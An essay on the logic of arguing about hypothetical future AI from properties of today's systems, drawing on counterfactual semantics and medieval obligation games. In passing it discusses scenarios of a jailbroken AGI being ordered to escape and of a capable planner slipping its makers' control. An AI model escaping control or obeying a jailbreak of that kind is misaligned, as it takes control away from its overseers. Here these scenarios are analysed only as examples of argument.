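# Arguing about hypothetical future AI using properties of today's systems

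## What does it mean to change the capability assumption partway through an argument?

Debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often concern systems that nobody has built yet. People suppose that a certain kind of system exists and ask what would follow. Any such argument needs an assumption about what the system can do, and it is easy to start with one assumption and finish with another without noticing.

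Suppose one speaker says, "Imagine an AI that is far better than any human at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Could we still switch it off?" The other answers, "Last week a chatbot sent me to a restaurant that closed years ago, so I'm not worried." The second speaker has changed the subject by answering a question about an AI that can outplan everyone with evidence about a product available today.

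The chatbot's mistake is weak evidence that nobody will build the imagined system for a long time, and the second speaker could fairly have used it to argue that. He could also have accepted the imagined system and argued that people would still be able to switch it off, perhaps because it would run in data centers they control. Instead he used the mistake as evidence of what the system would be like.

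### The terms

The chatbot in the exchange is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and agents. Developers first train an LLM to predict text and then train it further. Seth Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists roughly four current training objectives: predicting the training data, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. The later training matters for arguments about future AI because something true of today's LLMs may be true of text prediction in general, or may only result from how developers did the later training on one year's models.

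Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions vary widely. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people argue about AI's future, use the term for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence "across a range of different tasks", and add that they have nothing very precise in mind. In the discussion of *AGI is Here*, an online post, one commenter calls AGI "a cloud of things" and thinks debating whether it has arrived is a waste of time. Another replies that the definition is strict enough, and that AGI is a program that can do any task a human can do by operating a computer. Two people can therefore agree that AGI is coming while one pictures a machine that can do a range of tasks and the other pictures one that can do any task.

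Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. IBM explains that a system that only wins at chess does not qualify, because a superintelligence must outperform humans at any task people might expect a human to perform.

Alignment, as distinct from capability, concerns whether an AI system's aims and conduct are those its makers and users intend. Herd describes alignment research as an attempt to give advanced AI goals that fit humanity's own, so that people do not end up competing with what they have built. He says the work is tricky because developers train AI rather than program it. A system could be very capable and badly aligned, or the reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause extinction, similarly distinguishes assessing whether a system has a dangerous capability from assessing its propensity to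 use it.

The capability premise of an argument is the assumption, stated or unstated, about what the AI system can do. A premise shift is an unannounced change in that assumption from one step of the argument to the next. Somebody who says "now consider a weaker system" also changes the premise, but this is not a premise shift, because the listener can follow the change and object to it.

Accepting a supposition does not require believing it. This is useful when reasoning about superintelligence, whose future existence "can neither be conclusively proven nor disproven" (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). The article compares the problem to predicting whether China will invade Taiwan. An official can work out what an invasion would demand of her department without thinking one is likely, but she must assume throughout her analysis that the invasion happens.

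### The pattern and its forms

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Suppose an AI system with capability C.
2. Point out that some other system, which lacks C, has property X.
3. Conclude that the supposed system has X.

In the restaurant exchange, C is superhuman planning and persuasion, and X is a tendency to make confident mistakes. The conclusion may be true, but it does not follow from the previous two steps without the added premise that a system would still have X after gaining C.

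*SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow written specifications of their behavior, contains a fuller example. In it, a user asks how advanced AI will become and whether it could eventually control humans. The sample answer begins with the concession that future systems may excel at increasingly complex prediction and optimization. It then lists what "current AI architectures" lack: general intelligence that transfers across domains, goals of their own, the ability to improve themselves beyond their design, and any intrinsic motivation for power. The conclusion drawn from this list is that advanced systems will "likely remain sophisticated tools".

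The first item on that list is the weak point. Intelligence that transfers across domains is more or less what people mean by AGI, so the answer uses the absence of AGI today as a reason to think that advanced AI will not act like AGI. The item about power is harder to judge, because a drive for power might or might not come with greater ability. Skeptics, who think catastrophic AI risk is small or remote, and worriers, who think it is serious, disagree partly about this, but the sample answer settles the question by describing present AI.

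People make this mistake in three ways. The most obvious is to assume that the hypothetical system has a limit or virtue of today's systems. For example, someone might argue that a superintelligence would be harmless because today's chatbots are polite and mostly do what their users ask.

Someone can also change the capability assumption by giving the same system different levels of capability in two premises. One premise might be that an AI could talk its way past any guard, and another that it would not be smart enough to understand what its makers meant by an order. Each premise might be true of some system, but the argument works only if both are true of the same one. A listener who checks the premises one at a time will miss the problem.

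An argument can combine premises about today's AI with premises about more capable systems and still hold together. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into numbered premises, lists two such premises for one pessimistic speaker. The first is that developers train current AI systems on computers connected to the internet. The second is that security systems have holes which "a sufficiently intelligent AI" could exploit. The first premise describes what companies do, and they could go on doing it with much stronger systems. The argument relies on a forecast that they will, which a critic can dispute on its merits.

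The last way is to advance the AI and leave the world around it unchanged. Somebody supposes AGI and then says that it would take decades to matter to the economy, because firms have always been slow to take up new machines. The fact carried over from the present is about diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay on why AI had not yet spread further through the economy, quotes an answer from Steven Byrnes, who writes about AGI. He says that skilled and entrepreneurial immigrants manage to integrate into an economy immediately, and that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. This answer works well against somebody who has supposed a system that can learn a job as a new hire does, but it raises the capability assumption if they have supposed only a system that is very good at answering questions.

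Loose vocabulary makes this kind of shift easier. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, a skeptic's essay against people who worry about AI, complains that people in the industry use "AI" to mean sometimes LLMs, sometimes chatbots and sometimes what audiences saw in *The Terminator*. From the other camp, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* similarly argues that researchers who study existing models and theorists who expect alignment to be very hard disagree because of a "mismatch between their subject matters". Since each side accuses the other of changing the subject, it is plausible that both sometimes do.

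### The exchange over "almost-X"

The most explicit statement of the pattern comes from an argument between two people who both take AGI seriously. Herd expects AI companies to try to make the first AGI safe by training it above all to follow instructions, and his post examines that plan. One obstacle is jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model breaks its own rules. Herd points out that if AGI were as easy to jailbreak as current systems, any user could order it to escape and put that user in charge of the world. He assumes that reports of people jailbreaking every new LLM within an hour or so are correct, and he sees no noticeable trend toward real resistance as LLMs have progressed. He concludes that "we should probably anticipate" that AGI built on LLMs will be at least somewhat vulnerable.

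A LessWrong commenter on the post objected that Herd was "massively overanchored on current AI technology". The commenter wrote that AGI means an agent that can do research by itself, play games against clever adversaries, and detect and patch its own biases, and that one could not judge from the flaws of current LLMs how well such an agent would resist people trying to trick it.

Herd agreed there was a good chance that a real AGI would be coherent and introspective enough to make jailbreaking a non-issue. But he said it might remain an issue because, in his scenario, an advanced LLM would still be generating the system's thoughts. He also defended his general approach, arguing that alignment researchers can reason in much more detail about a specific, likely type of AGI than about every type at once, and that the detail is valuable if that type arrives.

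The commenter then narrowed the complaint, granting that the first AGI might well be LLM-based but objecting to Herd's frequent use of the reasoning step "current tech has property X, therefore AGI has property almost-X". The commenter called this step invalid when X is "entangled with properties of AGI that LLMs don't currently have", and compared it to the reasoning in old science fiction. Those writers reasoned that computer programs cannot handle intuition or emotion, that an AI is a computer program, and that an AI will therefore be a cold calculator which a paradox can disable. They neglected the "intelligence" part of the idea because they focused on the "program" part.

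The comparison is good because LLMs are computer programs that easily handle vague, emotional language. The word "almost" is also useful, since few people claim that AGI would be exactly like a chatbot. Many allow for some improvement but still start from the chatbot, an error that is harder to notice and can be just as serious.

Herd replied that there is merit in avoiding unnecessary premises when they might be wrong, and also in reasoning from premises "when they allow more progress, and they're likely to be correct". He said one has to decide case by case which consideration weighs more. This seems right. For jailbreaks, Herd could draw on successive generations of models, each more capable than the last and none, as he saw it, clearly harder to break. That is some evidence that resistance does not simply come along with capability. The commenter's best answer is that noticing and repairing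 one's own weaknesses is a new ability, outside the range of models Herd was looking at. Neither of them could settle that by pointing to current LLMs alone.

Herd's inference from today's LLMs made AGI look more dangerous, so the pattern shouldn't be put down to wishful thinking. He worries about humanity's long-term prospects, which he puts at around 50%.

### Why it matters outside the seminar room

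Descriptions of "current AI" go out of date within months. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, January 2026) discussed a figure of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The title of a later METR report describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

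METR's older estimate had time horizons doubling every seven months, or growing a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) reported early that year that the pace had risen to about tenfold a year. Its author expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. If a law takes two years to draft and pass, the systems in use when it takes effect would handle longer tasks than the systems its drafters knew. The tasks would be about eleven times as long at the older pace, or about a hundred times as long if the newer pace lasted.

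Even at a single point in time, the capability of "current AI" varies by task. The second International AI Safety Report says leading systems have achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still fail at some seemingly simple tasks, according to highlights reprinted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026). Someone who wants to contrast a supposition about AI with a fact about current systems can therefore choose either the Olympiad result or the failures.

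Officials have to make policy for systems that do not exist. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many prominent researchers, that warned of extinction from AI. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary General, António Guterres, responded with proposals toward global governance of AI. According to Fisher and Severini, he presented the warning as the uniform view of experts who in fact disagreed, partly about whether AGI would transform society at all. Fisher and Severini also report the view of philosophers that even someone who understands current AI in detail cannot know "with certainty" what a still hypothetical AGI will be like. Policy can usually be made without certainty, but expertise about today's models is not automatically expertise about their successors, so deferring to technical experts does not remove the difficulty.

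The same difficulty appears in the debate over a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* responds, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." Taken literally, this is wrong, since a treaty can forbid people to build something that doesn't exist yet. But the drafters would have to define the forbidden system without an existing example to point to. They would need an explicit capability premise that inspectors could apply to real machines.

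A mistake in that premise could have lasting effects. Jack Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic and was an early proponent of regulating the training of large models. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, he warns that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when AI risks will arrive, and at what scale and severity. He calls this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now, because governments are slow to give up powers once they have them.

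## When we suppose something that is not so, which facts may we keep?

The sentence "AI does all office work" implies very little on its own, without settling what happens to wages, who owns the AI, or whether people still need plumbers. To conclude more, a reasoner has to combine the supposition with facts about the actual world, some of which would stop being true if the supposition held. A reasoner therefore can't avoid carried-over facts, which are facts about the present kept in place inside a supposition. When Herd and his commenter argued about jailbreaking, both relied on carried-over facts and disagreed about one of them.

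Philosophers treat this as a problem about conditionals, claims of the form "if A, then B", where A is the antecedent and B the consequent. An example is "If AI did all office work, wages would rise." The speaker has in mind AI that costs about as much as the staff it replaces but does better work, so the economy grows and people find good jobs elsewhere. The logical questions are the same whether or not the economics is right.

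### Adding the supposition and making room for it

The usual starting point is a 1929 remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. He suggested that when two people disagree about whether q will happen if p does, and are unsure about p, they add p hypothetically to what they know and argue about q on that basis. Robert Stalnaker later extended the idea to antecedents that people believe to be false. In the resulting procedure, the Ramsey test, a person adds the antecedent to her beliefs, adjusts the rest as far as consistency requires, and sees whether the consequent follows. Swanson, in *A Friendly Amendment to the Standard Analysis of Supposition*, describes much the same picture of supposing in general and thinks it mostly right. On this picture, someone who supposes something adds it temporarily to what she accepts, then reasons as she would if she believed it.

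In the office example, the first step is easy, but people disagree about the second. We obviously have to drop "millions of people do office work", and we can obviously keep "people need plumbers". It is harder to decide about "few people are out of work". The supposition doesn't contradict it, so consistency alone gives no reason to drop it, but anyone who keeps it has assumed a good part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

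Nelson Goodman identified this difficulty in 1947 with the example of an unstruck match, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) retells. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, but only given that the match is dry, the room has oxygen, the wind is light, and so on, with no clear end to the list. The speaker is relying on those facts, but she can't rely on every fact, because one of them is that the match did not light. That fact is logically compatible with striking the match, and if she kept it, she could prove that the room must have been airless or the match wet.

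Goodman proposed keeping only the truths that are "cotenable" with the antecedent, but that term is hard to define. Logical compatibility is too weak, as the unlit match shows. The natural alternative is to call a truth cotenable if it would still be true if the antecedent were true, but that uses one conditional to explain another. To find out whether low unemployment is cotenable with AI doing all office work, we would already need to know whether unemployment would be low if AI did all office work.

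A skeptic who imagines a very capable AI system with some weakness of today's chatbots has usually not contradicted himself, so calling him illogical tends not to answer his argument. A critic has to show that a system that capable would not have the weakness, and that requires evidence about AI.

Speakers also keep different facts for different purposes. W. V. Quine's example was Julius Caesar in command during the Korean War. Someone discussing Caesar's brutality keeps his character, gives him the weapons of 1950, and concludes that he would have used the atom bomb. Someone discussing his choice of weapons keeps his technical knowledge as well, and concludes that he would have used catapults. Either conclusion can be reasonable in its context. Two people who discuss "an AI running the tax office" may differ in the same way, if one imagines today's chatbot in the job and the other imagines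 a system good enough to be given the job.

### The nearest world

Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 proposed the account that is probably still the most popular among philosophers. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. "If A were so, B would be so" is true when B is true in the worlds where A is true that are otherwise most like ours. More exactly, Lewis required that some world where A and B are both true be more like ours than any world where A is true and B is false. If there is always a set of A-worlds most like ours, this amounts to B being true in all of them. Lewis also counted the conditional as trivially true if A is true in no possible world.

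Stalnaker's version selects a single nearest world, while Lewis allowed ties. The difference matters when a supposition leaves a lot open. Suppose AI could come to do all office work in two ways that are equally close to the actual world, and wages rise in only one of them. Then "wages would rise" and "wages would not rise" are both false on Lewis's account, but one of them is true on Stalnaker's, though perhaps nobody can tell which.

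Both versions let us keep some facts. The nearest world in which AI does all office work still has gravity, hungry people and electricity bills, because the supposition doesn't affect them. Someone who supposes a very capable AI can therefore properly point out that it would still run in buildings that need power. But we can't keep "most accountants are human", because it is false in every world where AI does all office work.

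The dispute is over what makes one world more like ours than another. Lewis first relied on an ordinary sense of overall resemblance, and Kit Fine showed in 1975 why that fails. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles at Russia. It seems true that pressing it would have started a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses the button, a wire fails and nothing happens is far more like the actual, peaceful world than a world in ruins is. If overall resemblance were the test, pressing the button would have made hardly any difference.

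An argument about AI can go wrong in the same way if it keeps facts just because they make the imagined world more familiar. Judged by overall resemblance, the nearest world in which AI does all office work is one where it somehow changes little else, so every supposition about AI leads to the conclusion that life goes on much as before.

Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking what makes a possible world close to the actual one. It matters most to avoid large and widespread violations of the laws of nature, then to maximize the region of space and time that exactly matches the actual world, and then to avoid small, local violations. Approximate resemblance in particular facts counts for little or nothing, "even in matters that concern us greatly". The wire's failure would be an extra small miracle that achieves only approximate resemblance, so the world with the war is closer. We therefore keep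 history as it was up to the supposed event and let events run on from there.

Even this is too simple. Someone invites you to bet on heads, you decline, and the coin comes up heads. "If you had bet heads, you would have won" sounds right, but it keeps a particular fact from after the moment you would have bet, namely how the coin landed. Lewis admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. Saying that we may keep the result because the bet has no influence on the coin leads back toward Goodman's circle, since "has no influence on" is close to "would be the same without".

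Deciding which facts to keep is harder when the supposition is large. To suppose that someone pressed a button, we need to change only the movement of a finger. No change that small and that late would have AI doing all office work tomorrow. We must suppose either that history diverged years ago or that years pass from now, and either way research, power stations, laws and schools will have changed too. Lewis's ranking gives little guidance on how much they should change, because many histories could lead to the supposed system, and each differs from the actual one in many respects. Michael Morreau has argued, using a theorem from voting theory, that there may be no unproblematic way to combine many respects of similarity into one overall ranking. When people imagine superintelligence and disagree about what the world around it is like, there may be no fact about similarity that settles who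 is right.

Two other approaches make the choice of facts more explicit. In premise semantics, which the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed, the conversation supplies one list of facts that must be kept and another of facts to keep where possible. A reasoner takes the antecedent and the first list, then adds as many facts from the second as are consistent with these. Sometimes there is more than one way to do this. If AI that could do all office work would need far more computing power than AI does now, a reasoner might keep today's price of computing or today's office budgets, but not both. The conditional is true only if the consequent follows whichever facts the reasoner keeps.

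The other approach comes from causal modeling. We draw a diagram of which variables depend on which, cut the arrows leading into the antecedent, set it to true, and recalculate everything that depends on it. In the office example, we keep the causes of AI progress as they are and recalculate wages. This gives a clear answer once people agree on the diagram, but they usually disagree about the diagram for a world with far more capable AI.

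### How one more detail reverses the answer

Now put a second conditional beside the first:

- If AI did all office work, wages would rise.
- If AI did all office work for a cent an hour, wages would not rise.

The reasoning behind the second sentence is that former office workers could no longer get office work at anything near their old pay, and would crowd into whatever jobs were left. A speaker can accept both sentences without contradiction, even though the second antecedent only adds a detail to the first. In the nearest worlds where AI does all office work, it costs about what capable AI costs now. Worlds where it costs a cent an hour are farther away, and wages behave differently in them.

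Philosophers call such a series a Sobel sequence, after Howard Sobel, and it can go on indefinitely. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, if I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race; if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg, I wouldn't have; and if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg racing against snails, I would have won. In ordinary logic, by contrast, whatever follows from a claim still follows when more is added to the claim.

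So "but at a cent an hour wages would fall" does not refute the first speaker, because it is about a different AI. It becomes an objection only if the critic also argues that AI good enough to do all office work would in fact be that cheap, so that the nearest worlds with such AI are already ones where it costs a cent an hour. That argument is worth having, and the first speaker may lose it, but it is about what else would be true if AI were that capable.

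For the same reason, conditionals do not always chain together. Consider the following:

1. If AI did office work for a cent an hour, it would do all office work.
2. If AI did all office work, wages would rise.
3. So if AI did office work for a cent an hour, wages would rise.

Someone who accepts the original pair will accept the first two lines and should reject the third. Line 2 was true of AI at roughly present prices, but line 1 supposes AI at a cent an hour. This is a small example of a premise shift. Each premise is acceptable alone, and the middle term, "AI does all office work", is worded the same way in both. Stalnaker's own counterexample concerned J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor, but it doesn't follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would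 have been a traitor.

The order of the two wage sentences also matters. They sound fine in the order above, but if someone first says, "If AI did all office work for a cent an hour, wages would not rise," and then, "If AI did all office work, wages would rise," the second sentence sounds wrong, or at least in need of an "otherwise". Irene Heim noticed this effect, which is hard to explain on the nearest-world account, under which both sentences should be true in either order.

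Kai von Fintel (2001) and Gillies (2007), the latter in *Counterfactual scorekeeping*, responded by reviving an older and stricter theory. They hold that a conditional is true when its consequent holds in every world under consideration where its antecedent is true. Speakers begin by considering a limited range of worlds. If somebody utters an antecedent that is false in all of them, the listeners expand the range to include some worlds where it is true, and those worlds remain under consideration. At first nobody is considering AI at a cent an hour, so "wages would rise" counts as true. The second sentence adds worlds with cheap AI. If the order is reversed, those worlds are already under consideration when the unqualified claim is made, and the claim is false because it has to hold for both cheap and expensive AI.

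Linguists have not settled the matter. Defenders of the strict theory also point out that the word "ever" sounds natural after "if", and that it tends to appear only where a true sentence stays true when detail is added. In *Sobel-esque Sequences and Felicity Judgments in Philosophy of Language*, Sennet and Fisher (2025) argue that neither the reversed sequences nor such words favor von Fintel, and that Lewis's account can explain the evidence at least as well when combined with a theory of what makes an assertion appropriate. Sarah Moss supplied that theory. Roughly, a speaker shouldn't ignore a possibility that somebody has just raised unless she can rule it out.

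The two camps give similar advice for arguments about AI. Once someone mentions a possibility, it affects how listeners hear the next sentence, so a speaker who wants to return to the earlier supposition should say so ("at today's prices, though..."). Both also suggest why premise shifts are hard to catch. Adding a detail to a supposition sounds natural, while dropping one sounds odd. A speaker can therefore make an imagined AI cheaper, faster or cleverer one clause at a time without sounding odd, even when the conclusion came from the first clause.

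### "If it is built" and "if it were built"

The grammar of a supposition can change which facts a reasoner should keep. The standard example comes from Ernest Adams. If we suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy (an indicative supposition), we conclude that somebody else did, since Kennedy was certainly shot. If we suppose that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy (a subjunctive supposition), we conclude that Kennedy would presumably have left Dallas unharmed. According to *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2022), people should respond to an indicative supposition by judging as they would if they had learned it was true. They should respond to a subjunctive one by judging how things would be if a "local miracle" or an "ideal intervention" had made it true.

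Each kind has a corresponding rule for probabilities. For indicative suppositions the rule is conditionalization. The probability of X given S is the probability that X and S are both true, divided by the probability of S:

P(X | S) = P(X and S) / P(S)

Conditioning on S discards every world in which S is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. For subjunctive suppositions, Lewis proposed a rule called imaging, which moves the probability of each world in which S is false to the nearest world in which S is true. Worlds in which S is true also keep the probability they already had.

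A made-up case shows how much the two can differ. A civil servant thinks strict and lax rules on AI are equally likely over the next decade. She gives AI that can do all office work a 10% chance of arriving under strict rules and a 50% chance under lax ones. She also assumes that, for any world without such AI, the nearest world with it has the same rules.

| World | Her probability now | If it is built (conditionalization) | If it were built (imaging) |
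|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules, AI built | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| Strict rules, AI not built | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Lax rules, AI built | 25% | 83% | 50% |
| Lax rules, AI not built | 25% | 0% | 0% |

So if office AI is built, the rules will probably have been lax, because its being built is evidence that they were. If it were built, strict rules would be as likely as she thinks they are now, because imagining the AI doesn't change the rules. Neither answer is wrong, but if she and a colleague read the sentence differently, they can agree on every number in the first column and still disagree about whether a world with such AI would be well regulated.

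Which reading is better depends on the purpose. A forecaster who asks what the world will look like if AGI arrives wants the first, because she could infer something from its arrival about investment, politics and how well current methods worked. Someone deciding whether to build AGI may want the second. Eva and colleagues point out that two schools of decision theory disagree here. Evidential decision theorists evaluate an option by supposing indicatively that they take it, and causal decision theorists by supposing it subjunctively.

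The paper's own results compare these numerical rules with rules for plain yes-or-no belief. Logicians have one standard theory, belief revision, for learning more about a world that has not changed, and another, update, for learning that the world has changed. The paper counts a claim as acceptable if its probability reaches some threshold above one half. Under suitable conditions, conditionalization then agrees with revision, and imaging agrees with update. The paper finds no conditions under which conditionalization agrees with update or imaging agrees with revision. This is good evidence that the two ways of supposing are different activities, and that moving from yes-or-no judgments to probabilities does not remove the difference.

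Probabilities do help with another problem. Read strictly, "wages would rise" means that wages rise in every relevant world. Alan Hájek argues that most everyday "would" claims are therefore false, because physics nearly always leaves a tiny chance of a freak outcome. Even if we don't go that far, a "would" about advanced AI is normally short for "probably would", so one imaginable exception does little to refute it.

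### Staying inside a supposition

People rarely repeat "suppose that" in every sentence. Someone says, "Suppose a company builds an AI that does all office work. It would need an enormous data center. The neighbors would complain about the noise." Listeners understand that the second and third sentences still depend on the supposition in the first. The linguist Craige Roberts studied this in the 1980s and named it modal subordination.

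The word "would" is the main sign that a speaker is still describing the supposed system. If the speaker says instead, "It needs an enormous data center," the sentence begins to sound like a report on an actual machine, and "it" has nothing to refer to. A switch to the present tense often shows that the speaker has left the supposition. For example, a speaker might say, "Suppose an AI can outplan any human. It would want to keep running. But it makes things up." The last sentence may continue the supposition or describe today's chatbots, and the grammar does not show which. Because "AI" names both the supposed system and existing ones, a listener can easily take "it" to mean an existing one.

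### The medieval game of obligations

Logicians in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries held formal disputations in which a player had to reason from a supposition. They called these *obligationes*, after the duties the player took on. In the most common kind, *positio*, an opponent puts forward a proposition, the *positum*, that is usually false. The respondent may refuse it, but if he accepts it, he must defend it until the opponent ends the disputation. The opponent proposes one sentence after another, and the respondent must answer each with "I concede it", "I deny it" or "I doubt it".

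The basic rules suit any argument from a supposition. The respondent must concede what follows from the supposition and deny what conflicts with it. A sentence that does neither is called "irrelevant", and he answers it according to what he knows of the actual world.

Medieval logicians disagreed about what counts as following from the supposition. Walter Burley gave the standard rules in a treatise written at Oxford in 1302. Under his rules, a sentence is relevant if it follows from, or conflicts with, the *positum* together with everything the respondent has conceded and the negation of everything he has denied. In the early 1330s Roger Swyneshed proposed that only the *positum* should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* compares the two systems using worked rounds, and a round about AI works the same way.

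Let the *positum* be "AI does all office work", meaning that everything which does office work is an AI system. The respondent knows that people do most office work today. Say he also knows that every present AI system can be jailbroken, which no human clerk can be in the sense that applies to a model. The opponent proposes three sentences:

| Sentence proposed | Burley, in this order | Burley, last two swapped | Swyneshed, either order |
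|---|---|---|---|
| People do some office work | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Every AI system can be jailbroken | Concede | Deny | Concede |
| Everything that does office work can be jailbroken | Concede | Deny | Deny |

The first sentence is true but conflicts with the supposition, so the respondent denies it under both sets of rules. Under Burley's rules, the second is irrelevant, and he concedes it because it is true of today's systems. The third then follows from the *positum* and the second, so he must concede it too, and a weakness of today's AI becomes part of the imagined world.

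If the opponent swaps the last two sentences, Burley's rules give the opposite result. "Everything that does office work can be jailbroken" is now irrelevant, and it is false today because people do office work, so the respondent denies it. That commits him to saying that some office worker can't be jailbroken. Since all office workers are AI in the supposition, some AI system can't be jailbroken, and he has to deny that every AI system can. His answers are consistent in either order, but the opponent determined what they were by choosing which sentence to ask about first.

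Swyneshed's respondent gives the same answers in either order, but those answers are inconsistent. He has accepted that AI does all office work and that every AI system can be jailbroken, yet denied that everything which does office work can be jailbroken. Swyneshed knew that his rules allowed this. In *Roger Swyneshed's obligationes*, Dutilh Novaes asks whether his game was about recognizing what follows from a single proposition, whereas she had interpreted Burley's as a game of keeping a growing set of commitments consistent. Consistency seems the more useful aim for somebody trying to work out what a world with advanced AI would be like. Most of the surviving treatises also side with Burley.

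Burley himself pointed out a worse problem with his rules than their dependence on order. An opponent can use them to make the respondent concede any falsehood that is compatible with the *positum*. *Obligations, Sophisms and Insolubles* (Read 2013) gives the example of a respondent who is not in Rome and is not a bishop. The opponent posits that he is in Rome, then proposes that either he is not in Rome or he is a bishop. The *positum* neither implies this nor rules it out, so he must answer according to the facts, and he concedes it because he is not in Rome. Together with the *positum*, it implies that he is a bishop, so he must concede that too. An opponent could likewise posit that AI does all office work and then propose, "Either AI does not do all office work, or AI is plotting against us." The respondent must concede this because the first half is true today, and must then concede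 the plot too. The same method could make him concede that AI is entirely loyal.

The trick works by carrying over a fact that is true only because the supposition is false. Richard Kilvington, another Oxford logician, saw this in the 1320s and proposed a different rule for irrelevant sentences. On the interpretation Read reports, the respondent should answer them as he would if the *positum* were true. The man would not concede "either I am not in Rome or I am a bishop", because if he were in Rome, it would be true only if he were also a bishop. The order in which sentences are proposed also stops mattering. But to apply the rule, a respondent needs to know what would be true if the *positum* were true, and Goodman could not answer that question without circular reasoning. William Heytesbury, a slightly younger colleague, rejected Kilvington's revision and returned to Burley's rules.

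Some modern scholars interpret the game as a theory of counterfactual reasoning. Read thinks this is wrong about Burley, and the bishop example strongly supports him, since nobody supposes that a trip to Rome would make a man a bishop. The game is still very useful as a record of what can go wrong when people fill in a supposition with facts about the present. Herd's argument about jailbreaking resembles the left-hand column of the table, except that he gave a reason to expect the weakness to last. His commenter wanted something like Kilvington's rule, under which the respondent may concede that AGI can be jailbroken only if that would still be true once AGI existed.

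Burley also required all the answers in a round to be for the same instant, a rule that suits a fast-moving subject. A man who concedes "You are sitting" and then stands up must go on conceding it until time is called, because he answered for the moment when the round began. In a debate about AI that runs for a year, a speaker following this rule would name a date at the start and keep describing "today's systems" as they were on that date. Swyneshed let answers to irrelevant propositions change with the facts, so a speaker following him would keep revising the account of what today's systems can do.

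## When does reasoning from today's systems make the argument fail?

Kilvington's rule was that a respondent should answer as he would if the supposition were true. Nobody can follow this rule perfectly for advanced AI, but people can often follow it roughly because they know something about why today's systems behave as they do. People bring up today's systems for different purposes, so a reader first has to work out what kind of reply someone is making.

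### Four replies that sound alike

Suppose a worrier says, "An AI that planned far better than any human could get out of its makers' control." A skeptic could answer in any of these ways:

| Reply | Example | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the capability premise | "Chatbots still make silly mistakes, so nobody will build your planner for fifty years." | How likely is such a planner? |
| Using a word in two senses | "AI does what we tell it. Your planner is AI, so it would do what we tell it." | Does "AI" mean the same thing both times? |
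| Carrying over a capability-sensitive property | "Chatbots do what we tell them, so your planner would too." | Would it still do so once it could plan that well? |
| Extrapolating for a stated reason | "Chatbots do what we tell them because companies train them to and don't release the ones that won't. Companies would treat your planner the same way." | Would that treatment work on such a planner? |

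A skeptic can legitimately reject the premise of the worrier's conditional, but that doesn't address what would follow if the premise were true. Logicians call it an irrelevant conclusion when the skeptic offers this rejection as an answer to the conditional. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, someone says that Calgary is the fastest-growing city in Canada. A sound argument that Calgary isn't the biggest city doesn't refute that claim.

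How much this matters depends on the decision. Suppose the worrier thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody builds the planner, and a 50% chance that it would then get out of control, so the risk of both is 10%. If a skeptic persuades her that the first figure should be 2%, the risk falls to 1%, and a government might reasonably spend less on it. An engineer who is about to switch on such a planner should still put the risk at 50%.

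The reply that uses "AI" in two senses commits the fallacy of four terms. A syllogism has three terms, and Fallacy Files' *Ambiguous Middle Term* explains that the middle one appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. If its meaning changes, nothing connects the premises. Lander University's *Four Term Fallacy* gives the example of an argument that a poor lesson beats a good one, on the grounds that nothing is better than a good lesson and that even a poor one is better than nothing. In the skeptic's reply, the middle term is "AI". If it means the chatbots on sale this year, the planner isn't one of them. If it means any artificial system, nobody has shown that AI does what we tell it. Replacing the word with a definition in both premises usually exposes the problem.

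The word "intelligent" causes more trouble than "AI" because people may use it in two senses while sincerely thinking they are using it in one. Someone might argue that LLMs score above the human average on IQ tests, that people with such scores can learn most office jobs, and that LLMs can therefore learn them too. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and argue that there are far too many kinds of goal and environment to combine into one score without arbitrary choices. They say that skill at IQ-style puzzles correlates, at best, with one type of ability in one species. For the same reason, they argue, skeptics cannot treat a bizarre failure on a few tasks as proof that a system lacks general intelligence.

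The skeptic can also carry over a property without using any word ambiguously. Here the skeptic admits that chatbots and the planner are different things but assumes that the planner will be obedient because chatbots are. This resembles the encyclopedia's example of a faulty analogy: a child who gets a new toy will want to play with it, so a nation that gets new weapons will want to use them. The analogy is faulty because the child plays for fun, and a nation has no such reason to use its weapons. Similarly, chatbots may be obedient partly because they can't do anything else for long, but the planner would be able to.

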